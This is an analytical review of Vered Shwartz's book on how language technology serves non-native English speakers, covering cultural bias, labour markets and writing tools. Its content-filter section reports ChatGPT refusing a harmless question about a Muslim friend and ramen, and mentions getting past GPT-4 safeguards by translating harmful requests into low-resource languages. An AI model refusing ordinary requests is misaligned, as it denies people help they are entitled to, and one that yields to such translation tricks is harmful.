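In general, Shwartz attributes the cultural mistakes to the web text from which LLMs learn about the world. Most of that text is in English, and most of the English comes from users in the United States. The models therefore learn American assumptions as the default, which Shwartz calls a North American lens. As an example of the imbalance, she cites reports that English made up 90% of the training text of Llama 2, an LLM from Meta.

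Shwartz adds two later stages of development that could have a similar effect. Companies train their models further on people's judgements of which answers are better, and those people don't represent the world's population equally. Companies also add safeguards that reflect the judgement of software engineers based mostly in the US.

The argument is plausible, but a large share of American text doesn't by itself determine a model's answers. Americans also write about other countries, and if a model's training data includes thousands of travel guides, some of them probably mention that tipping customs differ. The model may still fail to use that information. Tests therefore need to check both whether a model has learned the relevant facts and whether it applies them when the prompt doesn't mention culture.

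Better evidence comes from changing the training data and seeing whether the answers change. Mehar Bhatia, a master's student who worked with Shwartz, described such a case to UBC Science. A model was given a picture of a woman in Somalia getting a henna tattoo and asked why she might want one. It first answered that she wanted to buy henna. After training on data from a wider range of cultures, it answered correctly that she was about to get married. This supports Shwartz's view that the data are a cause of the problem, though a single picture can't show how much of the problem is due to the data.

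Tipping is Shwartz's most frequent example, and she has described two versions of it. In January 2024, she reported giving ChatGPT a story about a couple who left a 4% tip at a restaurant in Spain. ChatGPT suggested that they may have been unhappy with the service. Tipping isn't common in Spain, so Shwartz reads the 4% as a likely sign of exceptional service. ChatGPT's answer is a clear error because it applied American customs even though the story named the country.

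The other version, from Shwartz's November 2025 post, mentions no country. Asked why someone tipped 5% at a restaurant, LLMs suggested bad service, a tight budget or a miscalculation. Shwartz objects that they missed the possibility that the person lives somewhere with different customs. But asking why implies that 5% needs explaining, which in English suggests a North American setting. A waiter in Vancouver would probably give the same reasons. A better answer would mention that customs vary, but leaving this out may just be a reasonable default.

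A model's cultural defaults can still do harm when they affect many people. Someone from Madrid who asks about tipping in English gets an answer about a custom they don't have, and may not notice. Shwartz is more worried about software that helps make recruitment or health care decisions, where an American default could count against applicants or patients whose behavior is normal in their own culture. Her tipping examples make that risk believable but don't measure it.

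### Content filters

The safeguards that companies add to chatbots can also cause cultural mistakes. A content filter predicts whether a request could lead to harmful or offensive text and, if so, makes the chatbot decline. Shwartz gives the example of asking ChatGPT whether she could take a Muslim friend out for ramen. The question was considerate, because ramen broth often contains pork, which observant Muslims don't eat. ChatGPT began to answer, then stopped and produced a message about hate speech.

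Shwartz thinks the word "Muslim" in the question about a friend triggered a filter. She calls such filters superficial and explains that developers have little control over what their models produce and little understanding of how they work. She adds that the filter hurts the people it was supposed to protect. She is probably right about the cause, but it would be easy to check by asking the same question about a Jewish or vegetarian friend and repeating it several times.

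According to Cambridge University Press's summary of chapter 9, the filters' refusals can seem overcautious to people from more direct cultures because the filters follow the norms of developers who mostly live in North America. This may explain refusals to answer questions about sex or politics, but not the refusal in the ramen case. That looks like a classification error, since few North Americans would find the question offensive.

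Users can also sometimes get around filters by rephrasing a harmful request or translating it into another language. Shwartz cites a 2023 paper by Yong, Menghini and Bach on getting past GPT-4's safeguards with low-resource languages. A filter that reacts to surface wording can therefore refuse an innocent question in English and let a harmful one through in another language.

In another example, a user asked Google's Gemini for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and it produced a racially diverse group. Ankerstein attributes this to a correction for an earlier bias, since image generators had tended to show white people by default. The correction makes sense for a request such as "a doctor", which leaves the person's race open, but a request for German soldiers in 1943 largely determines the soldiers' race. As with the tip in Spain, a general default overrode information that the user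 had supplied, although the assumptions behind the two mistakes were quite different.

### Ankerstein's retests

Ankerstein tried two of the book's examples again in January 2026. ChatGPT now explained that Stevie Wonder would make the announcement during the concert and have the surgery at another time. It also described how tipping customs differ across North America, Europe and Asia. Ankerstein concludes that the technology is advancing fast. Shwartz warns in the book that some of her claims about what AI can't do may be out of date by the time people read them.

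The headline result is more direct than the tipping result, because Ankerstein entered the same headline. A chatbot that can list tipping customs when asked about tipping has the knowledge, but Shwartz complained in November 2025 that LLMs failed to use it when explaining one person's small tip, so both observations could be correct.

Single prompts are also weak evidence. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so the same question can get answers of different quality on different days. A model that is right only half the time would pass two such tests a quarter of the time. Small changes in wording can also change the answer. And once an example has appeared in articles and talks, that discussion may enter the training data, so a model can learn the answer to one headline without getting better at interpreting headlines in general. Most of the original failures were also single prompts,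 so they call for the same caution.

A fairer test of the tipping example would give a model the same story set in Spain, the United States, Japan and a dozen other countries, vary the size of the tip, and repeat each version many times. A model with a North American lens would attribute a small tip to dissatisfaction wherever the restaurant was, whereas one that only assumed a North American setting by default would do so only when the story didn't name a country.

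### Combining several models

Shwartz sees limits to the obvious remedy of more varied training data. Developers want as much text as possible, so they won't discard most of their English data to give Korean an equal share, and some languages don't have enough text online. In the interview with UBC Language Sciences about the book, she proposes training several specialised LLMs, asking them the same question in several languages, and combining the answers in an interface where users can explore the perspectives. She concedes that this is imperfect but prefers it to a single perspective or a "wall of text".

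This would help with the question about the 5% tip. A model trained mainly on Spanish text might treat the tip as ordinary, and the user would see that the answer depends on the country. It would help less with the cake recipe, because a cook needs one temperature rather than several perspectives on it.

Language is also a rough stand-in for culture. Shwartz acknowledged this in her study of time expressions, where she expected Portuguese speakers in Brazil and Portugal to understand the parts of the day differently. A Spanish-language model would have to cover both Madrid and Mexico City, which have different tipping customs. Speakers of low-resource languages would be the hardest to include, and their customs are also the least likely to be described in English text.

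## Whether the tools replace learning English, and what reviewers thought

Shwartz opens chapter 1 with a Monty Python sketch in which a Hungarian tries to buy matches in a London tobacco shop. His phrasebook is faulty, so he says that his hovercraft is full of eels. Shwartz uses the sketch to illustrate the danger of relying on a translation you can't check. Today's software is far better than that phrasebook, but she concludes that it "doesn't yet" make learning a second language obsolete. Its quality varies with the language, genre and topic, and people who trust it blindly risk embarrassment and misunderstanding.

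The word "yet" makes this argument depend on how good the software is. By 2026 the argument was much weaker for a Spanish speaker than for an Igbo speaker. Shwartz's other premises, that machines don't understand language as people do and that learning a language can foster empathy, depend less on translation quality. She concludes that the tools should augment people rather than replace them.

The phrasebook also suggests a more practical reason to learn some English. People usually understand more of a foreign language than they can produce, so someone with moderate English may notice that a translated email to a landlord is wrong, even if they couldn't have written it themselves. Someone with no English has to trust the software. Being able to check matters less as mistakes become rarer, but a single mistake in a lease or a medical history can still cause serious harm.

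### What "understanding" adds

Shwartz puts "understand" in quotation marks in her introduction and doesn't define it there. For a patient who needs to tell a doctor where it hurts, whether the software understands pain matters only if knowing that helps predict when the translation will be wrong.

In 2018, the claim that software doesn't understand language did help predict its mistakes. Google Translate turned 76 letters "i" into scripture when translating from Igbo, whereas a human translator would have recognised that they weren't a sentence. But such predictions can stop being true. ChatGPT misread the Stevie Wonder headline in 2023 and explained it correctly in 2026. Anyone who thought the headline required understanding must then either accept that the program has some understanding or decide that the headline never required it. The second choice preserves the claim, but the claim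 no longer helps people decide when to trust the software.

In her interview with UBC Language Sciences, Shwartz says that people in a conversation know where they are, what their relationship is and what they said last time, while software mostly lacks this context. Developers could provide more of it by giving an assistant access to more of the user's circumstances. She also believes that exchanges with language technology are mostly transactional, and that people probably don't feel the same as they do with another person, even when a chatbot expresses empathy or says "uh". Better output might not change that. This applies more to chatbots than to translation, though, because two people who talk through a translation app are still talking to each other.

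### Does learning a language build empathy?

Shwartz argues that learning a language can foster empathy and help bridge differences, because language conveys a culture's values and traditions. The closest evidence is a review of 105 studies from 2020 to 2025 by Xueli Zhang and colleagues, which Trent (2026) summarises in *AI Can Translate. It Still Can't Learn the Language for You*. The review describes six kinds of personal growth associated with language learning. One is well-being and identity, and another is cognitive ability, which includes social cognition (making sense of other people).

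Trent, who built a tool connected with his study of Scottish Gaelic, concludes that learning a language and translating it are different kinds of work. That seems right, but it doesn't establish that learning causes empathy. People who choose to study a language may already be more curious about others. Testing the premise would also require comparing language learners with people who get to know each other through software. KQED's *Will We Still Learn Languages When Machines Can Translate?* (2026) includes one such case, an AI-assisted conversation that brought two future in-laws together. In the same programme, the sociolinguist Abby Walker argues that people will keep learning languages, partly for reasons that have little to do with getting a message across.

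Conversation also tests skills that using prepared phrases doesn't. Sataua (2026), in *Technology can supply the words*, distinguishes speaking smoothly from being proficient, which depends on how a speaker copes when a conversation goes off script. Shwartz's researcher who lectures with ease but struggles with small talk illustrates this difference. The language experts in Sataua's article think technology can teach vocabulary and grammar, but that proficiency still requires other people.

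If empathy is the reason to learn languages, it applies at least as much to native English speakers as to Shwartz's readers. EFL speakers in Vancouver have to learn about another culture, while their English-speaking neighbours can more easily rely on software instead.

### Demand for languages at work

American employers seem to have become less interested in foreign languages. The Oxford economic historians Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local US labour markets after Google released its translation app in 2010. Places that adopted Google Translate more heavily had weaker translator employment. Those places might have differed in other ways, so the researchers also used an instrumental variable, which isolates the part of adoption that an outside factor explains, and placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where translation software should have had no effect.

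In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 fewer translator jobs emerged between 2010 and 2023 than would have without the technology. This is a shortfall in growth, not a count of dismissals. Later figures look worse. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of translators has fallen markedly in five years and their share of US employment is almost 20% below its peak.

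Shwartz expected a milder outcome for white-collar work in general. In an interview with Phan Nay (2025), *AI May End Some Jobs. It Will Create Others*, she predicted that most jobs requiring higher education would change but not disappear. She called it premature to replace employees with LLMs, since an expert still has to verify the output, and short-sighted to cut entry-level jobs, since mid-level employees start there. The translation figures don't refute her, since a profession can shrink by a fifth and survive, but they suggest that employers may not wait until the tools meet her standards.

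Llanos-Paredes and Frey also found lower demand for all five foreign languages they studied: Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French and German. According to Frey, job advertisements asking for these languages declined less in IT and engineering. English isn't among the five because the study covers a country where employers mostly assume applicants speak it. For EFL speakers in America, the result is therefore about the value of the language they brought with them. A Mexican immigrant in Texas could find that employers care less about Spanish but still expect English.

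Evidence on English itself is weaker. An OECD paper, *The demand for language skills in the European labour market*, analysed online vacancies in the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2021. Employers explicitly required English in 22% of them, while German, Spanish, French and Mandarin each appeared in 1% to 2%. Employers asked for some English in about half of the advertisements for managers and professionals. Google had switched to neural translation five years earlier, so good translation software had evidently not made English unnecessary, though these figures predate ChatGPT.

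HCAMag's *AI pushes demand for English skills higher* (2026) reports a more recent survey, in which 81% of employers said AI tools increase the need for English at work. The survey covered 1,325 people responsible for hiring and personnel in 17 countries. Its publisher, ETS, sells the TOEIC English test, so it has an interest in the result. Jha (2026), who wrote *English Proficiency is Workforce Infrastructure*, is the ETS manager in charge of products for institutions. What employers say about AI may also differ from how they hire.

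Still, one plausible reason for the result is that LLMs typically perform best when prompted in English, as Shwartz notes in her November 2025 post, so a worker who knows English may get more out of them. Translation software could have the opposite effect by reducing the need for English. Frey thinks a small firm in Dhaka could use it to bid for projects abroad. Repeating the OECD's count of vacancies with 2026 data would help show which effect is larger.

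### Writing assistants and style

Software that suggests the usual English phrase helps someone who writes "eat balanced". But Ankerstein reports that the book also warns that writing tools may erase an author's voice and reduce differences between dialects and individuals. Users may also change how they communicate so that machines understand them, and Shwartz fears that these habits will spread to conversations with people.

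Ankerstein is "less convinced" that these are serious problems, because people adapted their style to the situation long before AI and will probably add talking to computers to their skills. The American accent Shwartz used with Alexa supports this reply, since she chose it deliberately and could drop it. Autocomplete leaves less room for choice because it suggests words before the writer has finished the thought.

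Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how autocomplete affects people's writing. They recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived there since birth. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English on a favourite food, a favourite celebrity and a favourite festival, plus an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Whenever they paused, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. They could press tab to accept a suggestion or keep typing.

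On average, 53% of the text in the Indian participants' essays came from the suggestions, compared with 42% in the Americans'. The researchers then measured how similar the two groups' essays were, on a scale where 1 means the closest match. They also trained a program to predict each writer's country.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task, Indian writers | 278 seconds | 180 seconds |
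| Time per task, American writers | 232 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Similarity between Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails changed most. When they were written with suggestions, the program was right 60% of the time, compared with 55% if it had always answered "India". The emails mentioned no festivals or dishes that could show where the writer was from, so the suggestions must have affected style as well as subject matter. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because a grammar checker found no significant drop in errors in the Indian essays.

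The two groups' essays could also become more similar because both borrowed GPT-4o's phrases, even if neither group moved towards the other's style. Agarwal and colleagues therefore compared essays written with suggestions in each country to unaided essays from the other. Indian writing moved towards unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing moved towards unaided Indian writing by 0.12. Indian writing moved more, as Shwartz would expect, but both shifts were small. The significance tests also overstate the certainty of the results, because they treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent although each essay appears in dozens of pairs.

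The paper's other main claim, that Americans gained more efficiency, needs qualifying. Both groups saved a similar share of their time, 35% for Indians and about 30% for Americans. The Americans gained more only when the gain is divided by the number of suggestions accepted, because the Indians accepted more suggestions.

With suggestions, Indian writers used a more varied vocabulary, about as varied as the Americans', which an English teacher might welcome. The loss of cultural detail is easier to see in what they wrote about. One participant without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another, with suggestions, described a festival of family gatherings, "happiness and warmth". GPT-4o's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi, compared with none of the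 24 without. But the share who wrote about Christmas, always the first festival suggested, barely differed between the groups.

The experiment supports Shwartz's concern about writing tools more than her concern about habits. Participants didn't write another essay after the suggestions were switched off, so they may have gone straight back to their usual style, as Ankerstein would predict. Many Indians also use English throughout their education and work, so the results may differ for people who learned it as a foreign language. People who know less English may find it harder to reject a fluent phrase that isn't quite what they meant.

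### Advice to users and developers

Shwartz advises users to find uses that help them while staying careful, curious and skeptical. She wants schools to teach critical thinking and how AI works. When she spoke to Phan Nay, her main concern was that people rely on LLMs even though the models fabricate facts. She mentioned a lawyer in British Columbia who had cited court cases that ChatGPT invented.

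That lawyer could have looked the cases up. EFL speakers often can't check a translation in the same way, and skepticism alone won't help them if they can't check. Those who know the least English also depend on translation the most. They can use a different program to translate the English back into their own language, which will expose some errors, but a good back-translation doesn't guarantee that the English was right.

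Shwartz says developers have "a huge responsibility" to describe what their products can't do. She complains that chatbots' warnings about mistakes are in tiny print at the bottom of the page, where most people who don't already know about the problem won't notice them or take them seriously. A warning beside a doubtful phrase would be more useful to an EFL speaker than a general notice.

Shwartz mostly followed her own preference for human work. She writes in her conclusion that she could have left the book to AI, but she enjoys writing and had her "own ideas to express". In June 2025, she reported on the social network Bluesky that when she advertised for an audiobook narrator, 80% of the auditions came from AI voices passed off as people.

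### Existential threats and present harm

In the same interview with UBC Language Sciences, Shwartz criticised companies that warn of "existential threats" from LLMs. She argued that they want to convince the public their products are powerful enough to threaten humanity, and that this distracts from the harm the products already cause. The head of Anthropic predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Shwartz gave Phan Nay a similar explanation for this prediction, saying that the company is "trying to sell us a product".

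A commercial motive is a good reason to look for independent evidence, as it is with ETS and its English test, but it doesn't make the warning false. Academics who don't sell chatbots, such as Yoshua Bengio, have also warned of catastrophic risks. The warning also isn't purely an advertisement, because telling governments that a product could endanger humanity gives them a reason to restrict it.

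Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about catastrophic AI risks distract people from AI's immediate harms. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, they ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about those risks but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them more.

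So people can hold both concerns, and it makes some sense to. A hospital that relies on a hallucinating chatbot and a company that loses control of a more capable system have both deployed software they couldn't adequately check. Outside testing could help with either problem. Shwartz's objection is stronger where attention is limited. A legislature has only so many days for hearings, and a survey of the public can't show how the legislature divides those days between the two concerns.

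### The forecast of November 2025

Shwartz predicted in her November 2025 post that language technologies would improve, "but not dramatically (at least not soon)". She expected no dramatic breakthroughs soon on the lingering problems of hallucination, limited reasoning, overconfidence and societal biases. She argued that more data had driven recent progress and the supply was running out, so researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" for more ideas.

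The forecast about reasoning was outdated in less than a year. In October 2026, Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables or their negations. Computer scientists widely assumed that the worst-case running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables, n. The new algorithm's running time grows more slowly, which refutes this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI published its own refutation, with a machine-checked proof, the same month.

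Shwartz's reason for the forecast has proved more accurate than its timing. Before she wrote, companies had already begun to supplement web text with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training rewards successful answers. That is the kind of additional idea she called for, but it improved models' reasoning more than she expected.

The 3-SAT result is much weaker evidence about hallucination. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, often with software, so they can catch an invented step. An answer about a tenant's rights or a restaurant's customs can't be checked this way. A model can therefore get far better at mathematics and still make up a court case, so Shwartz's forecast about hallucination may yet be right.

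A model can be factually accurate and still be biased, for example by suggesting pizza first to everyone. Ankerstein got a better answer about tipping in January 2026, which is encouraging, but it came from a single prompt. Agarwal and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was already old when Shwartz made her forecast. The 2026 results on inequality between languages are mixed. Meta's translation models greatly increased the number of languages covered but improved quality much less.

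### The reviews

The book has few published reviews. Besides Ankerstein's review of February 2026, Ross Smith wrote a short one for the spring 2026 issue of *The Linguist*. Both reviewers come from the language professions, and neither examines the book's account of the technology in technical detail. The language magazine *Babel* was still looking for a reviewer in October 2025.

Ankerstein enjoyed the book and laughed out loud while reading it. She recommends it to general readers as an easy introduction and to experts for its fresh examples and informal style. Her "only true critique" is that Shwartz, a computer scientist, spends more time on how people use language than on how machines process it. The complaint is fair, because much of Shwartz's argument rests on the claim that machines don't understand language. Ankerstein also suggests that researchers could use Shwartz's criteria to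 evaluate language tools, but they would have to extract the criteria from the text because the book has no clear list.

Smith calls the book "thoughtful and engaging" and thinks Shwartz's knowledge of both language learning and computing gives her a unique perspective. He finds the title slightly misleading, since the book also covers writing, editing and language learning. He is relieved that the term "artificial intelligence" appears only three times.

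The reviewers differ most over the book's hopeful ending. Ankerstein says most such books end with cautious optimism, but this one convinced her. Smith accepts that the technology may help people understand each other, "though at what cost remains to be seen".
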